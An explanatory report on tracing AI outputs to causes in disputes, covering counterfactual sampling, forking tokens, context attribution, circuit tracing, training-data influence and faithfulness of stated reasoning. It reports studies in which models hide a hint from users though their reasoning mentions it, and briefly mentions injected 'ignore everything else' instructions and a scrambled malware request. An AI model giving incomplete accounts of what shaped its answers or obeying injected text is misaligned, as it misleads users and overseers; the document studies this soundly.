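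In the support agent example, suppose the sentence about Saturday raises the chance of a look-up from 0.637 to 0.9 and shrinks the other actions in proportion. With the unit-interval sampler, every random number that led to escalation now leads to a look-up, so the company would have to tell the customer that the sentence would certainly have helped. With Gumbel-max, the agent would still have escalated 28 percent of these cases. The answers differ because of the sampling code, which somebody probably chose for speed or convenience.

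Chatzi and colleagues prefer Gumbel-max because it has counterfactual stability, which means that a change can't make the sampler switch to another token unless that token's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original token's. The unit-interval sampler can violate this. If the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the number 0.65 selects B. If a new prompt changes them to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, B covers only 0.1 to 0.6, so 0.65 selects C. Gumbel-max would have kept B, because B's probability grew by the largest factor.

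Stability makes counterfactuals more intuitive, but that is a weak reason to use it in a dispute. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal's objection that whether stability is suitable depends on the application and must be justified by the field concerned. The relevant sampler for a disputed output is the one that produced it. If the service used the unit-interval method, a Gumbel-max analysis describes a different sampler from the one that answered the customer. If nobody knows which sampler ran, an honest investigator can only report the range of possible answers.

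### What happens when researchers reuse the noise

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, write a short story about a Captain Lyra who loses everything in her search for treasure. They then renamed her Maeve and regenerated the rest of the story. When they used new random noise to sample the words, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. When they reused the original noise, it followed the original for more than two sentences, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. When they instead deleted the word "trusty" from the description of the ship, only the story's last few words changed.

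They also ran a larger test on Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, an open model from the French company Mistral. They generated answers to 2,000 real user questions, replaced one word in either the first or the second half of each answer, and regenerated what followed. Across the resulting 4,000 texts, reusing the noise produced continuations closer to the original than fresh noise did. This held for both models and across a range of temperature, top-p and top-k settings. The unit-interval sampler also kept texts closer to the original, but less than Gumbel-max did.

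This closeness probably fades in longer answers. Each noise value is tied to a position in the text, so if a changed answer has one extra token near the start, every later token is selected using noise that was originally used for its neighbour. From then on, reusing the old noise is about as informative as drawing fresh noise. A fixed-noise result for a short action, such as "escalate", is therefore easier to interpret than one for the fourth paragraph of a letter.

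Fixed noise is more useful for detecting unequal treatment. In another experiment, Chatzi and colleagues asked the models for census data on fictional people, which left them with 114 people from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They then changed one attribute, such as sex, and regenerated the attributes that came after it. Men and women in the Llama data had the same median income, so comparing medians would have shown no difference. But when the researchers changed men to women with the noise held fixed, most incomes stayed the same or fell, and when they changed women to men, most stayed the same or rose. The samples were small, and invented people are a poor guide to how an agent would treat real ones. Still, an operator accused of discrimination could run the same test on its own records by changing the customer's name and keeping everything else the same, including the noise.

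Ravfogel and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed the model to test whether developers can correct one behaviour without altering others. For instance, they used MEMIT, an editing method, to make GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, place the Louvre in Rome. They also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activations, to make models more truthful or change how they write about gender. In another comparison, they paired Llama 3 8B with the version trained to follow instructions. For each pair, the original model completed 500 Wikipedia sentences from their first five words. They then inferred the noise behind each completion and replayed it in the changed model.

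Hardly any of these sentences were related to the edit, so a perfectly targeted change would have left almost all of them unchanged. Even the MEMIT edits, which had the smallest side effects, changed 10 to 15 percent of the text by edit distance. In the instruction-trained Llama's output, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player. Sentences about the Louvre itself also had side effects. For example, the original model wrote that a Bernard le Gendre had founded the museum in Paris in 1308, and the edited model wrote that a Pope Hadrian had founded it in Rome in 1108. Both accounts are false, but the edit was meant to change only the city.

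A developer could use the same procedure when an operator blames a model update for a bad output. The developer would infer the noise from the disputed text under the new version, then run the old version with that noise. If the old version almost always gives a different answer, the update probably caused the bad output.

That inference needs the right model and the full original prompt, and an investigator who has the wrong ones won't learn this from the procedure. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) even recovered "noise" from texts by human students, using a language model as a stand-in for the writer. They then replayed the noise under a prompt that asked for a higher or lower score, in order to produce an improved version of each student's summary or essay that still resembled the original. On one collection of school summaries, the agreement between the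 requested score and the score a judging model gave was 0.668 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.327 for the best alternative, although training on scored examples contributed to that result. The procedure returned noise for every student text even though no sampler had produced any of them, so inferred noise can't show that a particular model wrote a text. McNichols and colleagues also multiply the noise by an adjustable factor to make the new text more or less like the old one. This is sensible for teaching, but in a dispute it would let an investigator make the counterfactual as similar to the original as they liked.

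### Comparing two versions with shared noise

Developers and operators can also use shared noise to compare two versions of a system over many requests, since with separate noise one version may look better only because it had luckier draws. Suppose two versions answer a given yes-or-no question correctly 80 and 90 percent of the time. With separate noise, the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.25. With shared noise and a stable sampler, the better version is right whenever the worse one is, so the two differ in only 10 percent of runs and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The number of runs needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so shared noise reduces the number of runs needed by 64 percent.

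Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested Llama models with one and three billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in computer science. With shared noise, they needed 40 percent fewer samples to estimate the difference in accuracy between the models than with separate noise. The saving reached 75 percent for more similar models, such as a model and its compressed copy. It disappeared for very different models, whose scores were essentially uncorrelated even with the same noise. An operator that edits one sentence of its system prompt is likely to need far fewer samples to compare the two versions, since they will usually produce similar probabilities.

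Sharing noise doesn't change the average accuracy of each version, but it does change how often each version wins a direct comparison. In the example above, the worse version gives the better answer in 8 percent of comparisons with separate noise (0.8 × 0.1) and in none with shared noise. The better version's share falls from 18 to 10 percent. The gap is 10 points either way, so the ranking of two models stays the same, but the ranking of three or more can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared six models on 500 user questions, ten times each, with GPT-4o as the judge. With separate noise, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first place, with average win rates of 38.6 and 38.3 percent. With shared noise, the rates were 36.7 and 35.6 percent, and the uncompressed model came first alone. A provider could therefore cite the tie as evidence that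 compression did no harm, and a customer could cite the second ranking to dispute this.

### Resampling a text from every point

Researchers can also use fresh noise to find where a particular answer went wrong. They cut off the finished text after each token in turn, have the model complete each truncated version many times, and record how often each final answer occurs. If the share of wrong answers jumps from 20 to 90 percent between two neighbouring cuts, the token between them largely determined the outcome.

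Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call such a token a forking token. They tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. For each question, they generated one answer by greedy decoding. At every position in that answer, they took each alternative token with a probability of at least 5 percent (up to ten), generated 30 completions from it, and weighted the results by the token's probability. They used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in the distribution of final answers from one position to the next.

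| Task | Texts with at least one sudden change |
|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through flips | 0% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Word problems in algebra, multiple choice | 30% |
| School mathematics, open answer | 27% |
| Exam questions from many subjects | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% |

In the letter task, many of these changes occur where the model writes down the answer, as expected. Other changes show an error starting much earlier. One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972, and at the start the most common answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At the 34th token the model wrote "Mia", the beginning of "Mia Sara", and from then on almost every completion ended with her name. On a physics question, the model wrote an equation that gives 8.9 but began the result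 with a 9, which had a probability of 54 percent, compared with 29 percent for an 8. In a mathematics problem, the change came at an opening bracket before a remark that the answer didn't need.

An operator can't find forks just by looking for improbable tokens. Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's probability and its chance of being a fork, and many of the clearest forks were tokens the model had given a high probability. Asking the model for its confidence at the end doesn't help either. On the actress question, it was nearly certain of the wrong answer after writing the text that led to it.

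The researchers also estimated the chance that a text would get through sampling without any token that would have substantially changed the distribution of final answers. If $h_t$ is the chance of such a token at position *t*, the chance of getting through all *T* positions is

$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 - h_t)$$

The formula printed in the paper would make the survival chance rise over the text, but the reported curves fall, so the formula is presumably a misprint. A risk of only 1 percent at each of 150 tokens leaves a survival chance of 22 percent. Average survival rates for the seven tasks ranged from 13 to 33 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, because the coin task has a survival rate of just 20 percent even though the other method found no sudden changes in it. Bigelow and colleagues say that the two methods measure different things, but an investigator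 should be wary of relying on the survival rates alone.

### What resampling costs

The analysis used about a million tokens per text, which cost $2 at GPT-3.5's prices, or around $500 for the whole study. Spending $2 is trivial for investigating one serious complaint but far too much for checking every answer a service gives.

Sampling 30 completions at each point takes little compute, but the estimates are noisy. If the true share of escalations at some point is 20 percent, an estimate from 30 completions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a step from 15 to 25 percent may be due to chance. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many.

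Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much of the apparent instability comes from sampling error. They tested two models with eight billion parameters, Llama 3 and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 100 multiple-choice questions. With 200 completions per branch, this took 1.77 billion tokens, or about nine million per text. The differences between repeated estimates shrank with more completions, almost exactly as sampling error should. On two questions they used up to 1,000 completions, and in the example they show, the curve became smooth except at a few forks. Most tokens in these texts therefore didn't matter to the final answer, and much of the jitter in a curve based on 30 or fewer completions is sampling error.

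*Forking Fast* describes a program that reduces the number of completions needed by locating the likely forks and averaging neighbouring positions in the smooth stretches between them. With 30 completions per branch, its estimates were about as accurate as raw estimates from three times as many. But at the largest forks, which matter most to an investigation, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Skipping positions to save money also makes the estimates less accurate near forks. When cuts were 16 tokens apart instead of four, the error there more than doubled, and at wider spacings the analysis effectively missed the fork.

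All these tests used short texts with a handful of possible answers. When an agent works for an hour and can write anything, there are far more places to cut the text and no simple list of outcomes to count.

### Which steps of the reasoning matter

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or act, and researchers can resample it sentence by sentence. An older method interrupts the reasoning and forces the model to answer immediately. *Thought Anchors* (2025) explains why this can mislead. If the model always writes a necessary step late in its reasoning, a forced answer will be wrong at every earlier point, and the earlier sentences will all look equally useless. Resampling avoids this problem by letting the model finish its reasoning.

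Simply resampling a sentence creates another problem, since the model may replace it with a paraphrase. If the support agent's reasoning includes "This refund looks disputed, so a person should decide" and the replacement is "A human ought to handle this dispute", an unchanged result reveals nothing about whether the idea mattered. *Thought Anchors* therefore defines a sentence's counterfactual importance using only replacements with a different meaning. In the notation of *Thought Branches* (2025), the importance of sentence $S_i$ is

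$$D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where *p*(*A*) is the distribution of answers with the sentence in place, $T_i$ is its replacement, and *p*(*A*′) is the distribution of answers after replacements that differ in meaning. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If 90 percent of completions escalate with the sentence in place and 50 percent do so without it, the importance is 0.51. If the figures are 90 and 85 percent, it is only about 0.01. Despite the name, this measure uses fresh noise, so in Pearl's terms it describes an intervention.

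*Thought Anchors* found that, by this measure, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty, for example by reconsidering a step. Sentences that recalled a fact or carried out a calculation mattered less. An engineer who reads the agent's reasoning after the missed rent payment should probably start with the sentence where the agent states what it will do about the refund, even if a mistaken fact further down looks more damning.

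*Thought Branches* adds that removing a sentence once may not remove the idea, because reasoning models often return to it a few sentences later. An idea's resilience is the number of times a researcher has to remove it before it stops coming back. Suppose the engineer deletes the sentence about disputed refunds, but the idea returns two sentences later and the agent escalates the case as before. The importance score would then be close to zero, even though the idea may have caused every escalation. *Thought Branches* proposes a stricter measure that compares the original only with reasoning in which the idea never appears. This measure requires more runs, because few are usable when the idea returns in most of them.

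### Blaming an output and judging a design

Testing whether something caused a particular output requires reusing the noise from that occasion. For example, the interaction can be replayed with the current refund policy in place of the outdated one. If the replay leads to a look-up, the outdated policy made a difference to this customer, even if it raised the overall escalation rate only from 20 to 21 percent.

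Even without the stored noise, escalation rates can limit the range of possible answers. Suppose the agent escalates 20 percent of such messages with the outdated policy and 10 percent with the current one. Out of 100 runs, at most 10 of the 20 escalations could have happened anyway, so correcting the policy would have prevented at least half of them, whatever the sampler. The operator could not fairly reply that its mistake probably made no difference. If the rates were 20 and 19 percent, correcting the policy would have prevented between 5 and 100 percent of the escalations. That range is too wide to answer the customer's question without the stored noise or the stored random number.

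Whether the operator designed the agent responsibly depends on the rates themselves. These are the same whether the sampler uses Gumbel-max or the unit interval, and our judgment of a company's precautions shouldn't depend on that choice either. However, a fixed-noise replay may clear one company's outdated policy and implicate another's, even though both companies took the same risk.

Forks are more useful for judging a design than for assigning blame. Nobody chose the bracket that sent the mathematics answer in the wrong direction, so it would be unreasonable to hold anyone responsible for it. But if resampling shows that the support agent's decision nearly always depends on one early sentence about whether a refund is disputed, the operator knows where to put a check. An operator that found such a fork in testing and did nothing would find it harder to defend itself.

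The two kinds of experiment also differ in how much computation they need. If the noise was recorded, testing one change to the prompt takes a single run. Estimating a rate to within about 2.5 percentage points (two standard errors) takes roughly 1,000 runs if the true rate is 20 percent, and finding the fork in one text can take millions of tokens. The operator also needs a service that can continue a partly written text to run any of these experiments from a point inside a finished answer, and the forking analysis requires token probabilities as well.

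These experiments are harder with agents than with multiple-choice questions because a changed run may call a tool that the original run didn't, and the recording then has no result to return. If the support agent looks up order A173 only in the changed run, the engineer has to query the live system or make up a plausible reply. Either way, the agent's next step depends partly on information that wasn't available in the original run on Friday evening.

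## Experiments that trace an output to the prompt, the model's insides and the training data

A replay shows whether a particular change would have made a difference, but an engineer first has to decide which change to try. The support agent's context may contain hundreds of sentences, and the model has billions of parameters and learned from trillions of words. Attribution methods narrow the search by scoring how much each sentence, internal feature or training document contributed to an output.

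The scores explain why a token had a certain probability, but not why the sampler drew it. At a temperature of 1, escalation had a probability of about 0.2. Suppose an attribution method finds that the probability would have been 0.05 without the outdated refund policy in the context. The same policy was in the context in the four runs out of five that did not escalate, so it doesn't distinguish Friday's run from those. Only the random number 0.75 does, and nothing in the context, the model or the training data influenced it.

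A large effect still narrows the possibilities for a single case. When the company compared two refund policies, the escalation rate was 0.2 under the outdated policy and 0.05 under the other, so the outdated policy was necessary for at least three-quarters of the escalations that occurred under it. If the effect is small, the company still needs to replay the customer's case with the recorded random number.

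The methods need different kinds of access, which determines who can use them:

| What the method examines | What it needs | Who usually has this |
|---|---|---|
| The context | The full context, and the probability the model gives to a supplied text | Operator, if the service reports probabilities; an auditor with the operator's records |
| Internal features | The weights, and a trained replacement model | Developer; anyone, for some open-weight models |
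| Training text, by matching | A searchable copy of the training data | Developer; anyone, for fully open models |
| Training data, by influence | The weights, the training data and a lot of computing power | Developer |
| The model's stated reasoning | The reasoning text, and a way to rerun the model with changed prompts | Operator, if the service returns the reasoning |

### Which part of the context mattered

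A citation can point to a passage that supports a statement or to a passage that caused the model to write it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for causes. If the support agent misreads the refund policy and promises money that the policy excludes, no passage supports the promise, but the misread passage still caused it. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
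2. Delete a random half or so of them, and calculate how probable the original response is given what remains. The model doesn't write anything new, so this takes a single pass.
3. Repeat this with other random deletions, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from which sentences were present.

The formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

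where *p* is the probability of the original response, $v_i$ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if not, and the weight $w_i$ is that sentence's score. The left-hand side, the log-odds, can take any value, so it suits a sum better than a probability does. Suppose the outdated policy has a weight of 1.5. Removing it lowers the log-odds of escalation from about −1.4 to −2.9, which takes the probability from 0.2 to 0.05.

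The fitting procedure sets most weights to exactly zero, which is reasonable because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. That is why 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Leave-one-out, the obvious alternative, deletes each sentence in turn and would have needed 98 passes. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation for leave-one-out, partly by running it on a smaller stand-in model, but loses some accuracy.

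Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the scores in two ways. First, they deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the response fell. Second, they deleted random sets of sentences and used the scores to predict which deletions would lower that probability most. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects is called the linear datamodeling score. They ran both checks on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The method matched or beat every alternative they tried. One alternative, ranking sentences by the model's attention weights, worked nearly as well on Llama but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

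Both methods can give misleading results when the prompt contains duplicate passages. Suppose the outdated rule appears in the policy and again in an old reply to the customer, and either copy is enough to cause an escalation. Leave-one-out gives both copies a score of zero, because the escalation still happens when only one is deleted. Random deletion gives each copy about half the combined effect. Those scores identify the right passages, but a reader could wrongly conclude that deleting just one would help.

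An investigator also has to choose which part of the response to explain. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues score a single sentence, they keep the earlier part of the response fixed. If the agent first writes "This refund looks disputed" and then escalates, the escalation may depend almost entirely on that first sentence, so the policy that prompted the sentence may score near zero. The investigator should start from the point where runs diverge, even if that is well before the harmful action.

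Context attribution is more useful for assigning fault than the other methods in this section, because someone identifiable usually supplied each passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on contexts containing hostile instructions they had inserted, such as an order to ignore everything else. The inserted text got the highest score more than 95 percent of the time, which would help an operator show that an outsider had manipulated its agent. But some sentence scores highest in every context, and its writer may have done nothing wrong. The customer's statement that she disputes the charge, for example, could easily score higher than the outdated policy. The score shows that a passage affected the output, but the investigator still has to ask whether anyone should have kept it out.

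If the service doesn't report probabilities, an operator can delete passages from the prompt, run the agent repeatedly and count how often it takes each action. About 100 runs per deletion would usually distinguish an escalation rate of 5 percent from one of 20 percent, so 32 deletions would take about 3,200 runs. The customer can't do any of this because she sees only her own message and the reply.

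### What happened inside the model

If the context had been in order, the next question would be why the model responded to it as it did. A list of active neurons would not help much, since most neurons respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore built a substitute that is easier to interpret. They work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and their method produces an attribution graph, which is a diagram of the steps from a prompt to a token:

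1. Train a replacement model. It swaps the neurons in certain layers for millions of features, of which only about a hundred are active at each token. The researchers train these features to reproduce the output of the original layers, and many turn out to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. Fit it to one prompt. The researchers add an error term wherever the replacement falls short of the original. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and hold them fixed. On this prompt, the fitted model gives exactly the same output as the original.
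3. Calculate the connections. The influence of feature *s* on a later feature *t* is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is how active *s* is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. With attention fixed, a feature's input is simply the sum of these influences.
4. Prune the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the features, and the graph then explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour.
5. Group similar features and label the groups by hand.
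6. Test the graph on the original model, by suppressing a group of features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph showed one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another that skipped Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. The last test is especially convincing, because memorising only "Dallas, Austin" would not explain that answer.

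*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a medical example from the same research. The prompt described a pregnant woman with severe abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea, and the path in the graph went through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. After an intervention on the model, its top suggestion was instead to ask about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. Such a test could greatly help an investigator identify the diagnosis behind a piece of bad advice.

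Like the other methods, the graphs don't show why the sampler drew one token rather than another. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completed a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport with "basketball", which had a probability of 65 percent. One path in the graph raised the scores of basketball, football and other sports, while another raised the score of basketball and lowered that of football. The model calculates these scores before the sampler draws a token, so the graph would look the same on a run that produced "football".

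### How far attribution graphs can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Someone investigating a complaint can't switch to an easier prompt, so the one-quarter estimate is probably a better guide than the published examples to the chances of finding an explanation.

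One reason for caution is that the replacement model doesn't always match the original. For a small 18-layer model, the largest replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only 50 percent of test prompts. The researchers had excluded the prompts on which the model was most confident, so agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher. Fitting the replacement to one prompt removes the disagreement for that prompt, but the two models may still reach the same output in different ways. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is high enough for a graph to suggest what to test but too low to accept an untested graph as a finding.

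The graphs omit some steps altogether. When the model was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it chose B. The graph traced this choice to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns that the method holds fixed. The support agent also chooses from a short list of options, so its graph might omit the most important step too. The graphs also show only active features by default. This is a problem when the explanation is that a feature didn't activate, as when a model invents an answer because its "can't answer" features stayed off. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, which nobody can interpret.

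Work in 2026 has mainly made the method easier to use and extended it to other systems. Ameisen and colleagues had to group features by hand because no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. *ADAG* (2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies graphs to Gemma 3 4B, an open model that accepts images, though human experts still work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the graphs to image generators, but each graph explains only one feature at one position and one step of noise removal, so explaining a whole image would take a great many graphs.

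*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) found that when a model answered from retrieved documents, correct answers tended to have deeper and better connected graphs than answers that were unfaithful to the documents. The study trained a classifier on this difference. Such a classifier could flag answers for an operator to check, without anyone having to understand the graphs.

Explanations of this kind remain partial. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a circuit, meaning a set of connected components said to produce a behaviour, typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in that behaviour. Ideally, a circuit would be small, necessary for the behaviour and sufficient to produce it, but Barez and colleagues write that few circuits meet all three conditions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*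 (2026) accepts tests by intervention as valid in theory but argues that they take too much work to scale.

Developers could also train models that are easier to trace. Barez and colleagues describe language models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each behaviour involves far fewer components. These models perform worse for their size and cost much more to train. Nobody has yet kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and commercial models have billions. For now, it would be hard to blame a developer for not using this approach.

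Outsiders can produce attribution graphs for some models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, *circuit-tracer*, for popular open-weight models, with a website for viewing the graphs. The library requires a replacement model that someone has already trained. For a proprietary model, a customer or court would again depend on the developer's cooperation.

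A tested graph could support a finding that the model used an improper factor. If suppressing features for a customer's nationality cut the chance of escalation from 20 to 5 percent, the operator could hardly deny that nationality played a part. But a graph without such features wouldn't show that the model ignored nationality, because the method misses so much. A mechanism that researchers discover after months of work is also poor evidence that the developer should have known about it before release. And an investigator who can keep relabeling features until the results fit can find some explanation in a large graph. Lindsey and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their labels and groups before they measured the effects of their interventions, and an investigator in a dispute should do the same.

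### Finding copied text

The model's features come from its training data, and the simplest way to look for an output's origin in that data is to search for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. It takes 4.5 seconds on average to search several trillion tokens and show the documents that match a response of about 450 tokens.

The search is fast because of an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A program can find a phrase by looking at the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeating. About 42 steps are enough for four trillion tokens. Starting at each word in the response, the system looks for the longest sequence that also appears in the training data, and keeps only sequences that aren't part of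 a longer match.

A long and unusual match between an output and a training document is good evidence that the model reproduced text from its training data. A match on a short or common phrase is weak evidence, because the model could have produced the words without that document. "Escalate to a human" probably appears in thousands of documents, and a search can't show which of them, if any, made the support agent more likely to choose that action.

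Small changes to copied text also make the search less reliable. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. At ranking the true source first for passages of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower, out of 100, than a method that compares overlapping fingerprints. It did better on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. A model may therefore have copied a program even if the search doesn't find a match.

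The copied parts may also have little to do with a decision. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgements by an OLMo model and found that 86 percent of the copied tokens were in its reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in the decision. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, so some of this difference is expected. Still, text matching will rarely reveal anything useful about an agent whose harmful output was a one-word action.

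Matching works best for complaints about the text itself, such as a copied article or someone's private address. In those cases, a match shows that the developer trained on the material and that the model can reproduce it. Whether the developer was allowed to train on it is a legal question.

### Estimating the influence of training data

A training document can also affect an output without sharing any words with it. Influence functions estimate how the output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Barez and colleagues derive the formula as follows. Training finds parameters $\theta^*$ at which the average loss, a measure of the model's error on its training data, is as low as possible. If example *z* gets a little extra weight ε, the best parameters shift slightly, and the shift per unit of weight is

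$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L$, the gradient, shows how the loss on example *z* changes with each parameter. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss rises when the parameters move away from $\theta^*$. Dividing by it allows for the resistance of the rest of the training data. If *M* is some measure of the model's behaviour, the influence of *z* on it is

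$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta M(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*)$$

For the support agent, *M* could be the log-probability of escalation given Friday's context. A positive score would then mean that giving the training example more weight makes escalation more likely. *Concept Influence* (2026) points out that *M* must be differentiable, so that it changes smoothly with the parameters. The draw jumps from one action to another, so it can't serve as *M*, and the formula can only explain a probability.

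Removing one of *n* examples corresponds to setting ε to −1/*n*. For example, a model might have a single parameter that predicts a number, with half the squared error as its loss. Trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10, it settles on the average, 4. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower the parameter by (10 − 4)/4 = 1.5, to 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The formula's error shrinks in larger datasets, where each example matters less.

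The approximation has worse problems in real language models, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum and *H* often has no usable inverse. Barez and colleagues describe a repaired version that avoids both problems. It estimates how the model would change if one example gained weight while the model's parameters and other predictions stayed close to what they are now, and experiments confirm that these estimates are accurate. But it does not estimate what an author may want to know, which is what the model would have written if the developer had never used her book.

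She could answer her question directly by retraining the model without a given example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this the gold standard but considers it infeasible, because every example needs its own training run. Researchers often retrain on random subsets of the data instead, and calculate the same linear datamodeling score that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use for sentences. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) varied one property of the training data at a time and found that redundant and distracting material made attribution less accurate. Commercial models are probably trained on a great deal of both.

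Published results on influence estimates for language models aren't encouraging. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites others in which the estimates only weakly matched the actual effects of reweighting or removing training data. According to *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026), because retraining is expensive, researchers judge the methods partly by how useful they are for other tasks, such as choosing good training data. A method can help with that without identifying what caused a particular output. The accuracy of influence estimates for the largest commercial models is therefore largely unknown.

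The estimates also require a lot of computation. For a model with eight billion parameters, *H* has 6.4 × 10^19 entries, so every practical method relies on approximations. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) argues that even one gradient calculation per user request takes too much computation for large generative models, and proposes doing most of the computation in advance. The gradient-optimization method mentioned above trains two copies of the model, one to make the disputed output more likely and one to make it less likely, and compares their losses on each training example. This requires running both copies over all the candidate training data for every disputed output, which a developer might do for a serious accident but not for a missed rent payment.

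Influence estimates are too uncertain to support a finding of fault on their own, and the influence is often spread over so many documents that no single one accounts for the output. A developer could still use the estimates to decide where to look. If the highest scores all belonged to one batch of training conversations in which staff had escalated every difficult refund, the developer could retrain a small model without that batch and see whether escalations fell. An operator that has fine-tuned an open model on its own conversations could run a similar test, since it has the data and the weights.

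### The model's own account

The easiest explanation to get is the model's own. The support agent's output included "refund dispute" as the reason for escalating, and many models write out long reasoning before they act. But this text is also sampled output, and a reason can be plausible without having affected the decision. For example, Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. An explanation that the model carried the one would describe the method taught in schools, which doesn't appear in the graph.

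Researchers usually test stated reasoning by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours option C. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful account should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran such a test on open reasoning models and distinguished between the reasoning a model writes first and the answer it then gives the user. The difference was largest for three models:

| Model | Mentions the hint in its reasoning | Mentions the hint in its answer |
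|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A user who saw only the answers would almost never learn about the hint, while an operator who saw the full reasoning nearly always would. The last column shows that users can't rely on the reply alone to learn what influenced it. It doesn't show that these models gave false reasons, because an answer may leave out the hint simply to stay short.

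The overall rate is less certain because it depends on how the texts are judged. A Claude Sonnet model judged the stated reasoning faithful in 69.7 percent of cases, while a combination of keyword rules and another model judged it faithful in 82.6 percent. The two methods differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that appealed to the user's opinion. Models were also less likely to acknowledge social pressure than a hint that involved breaking a rule. The support agent might therefore give "refund dispute" as its reason for escalating even if it escalated because the customer sounded angry. None of these figures cover the proprietary frontier models that many operators rent, which may behave differently.

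Random sampling makes such tests harder to interpret. Some runs would have given the hinted answer even without the hint, and in those runs an account that doesn't mention it could be accurate. Researchers could identify these runs by removing the hint and reusing the original random numbers. Resampling the reasoning sentence by sentence, as in *Thought Branches*, can also test whether a stated reason affected the odds of the answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces circuits for selected parts of the reasoning to find where the text differs from the model's internal computation. Circuit tracing requires the model's weights, so most operators can't do it with a rented model.

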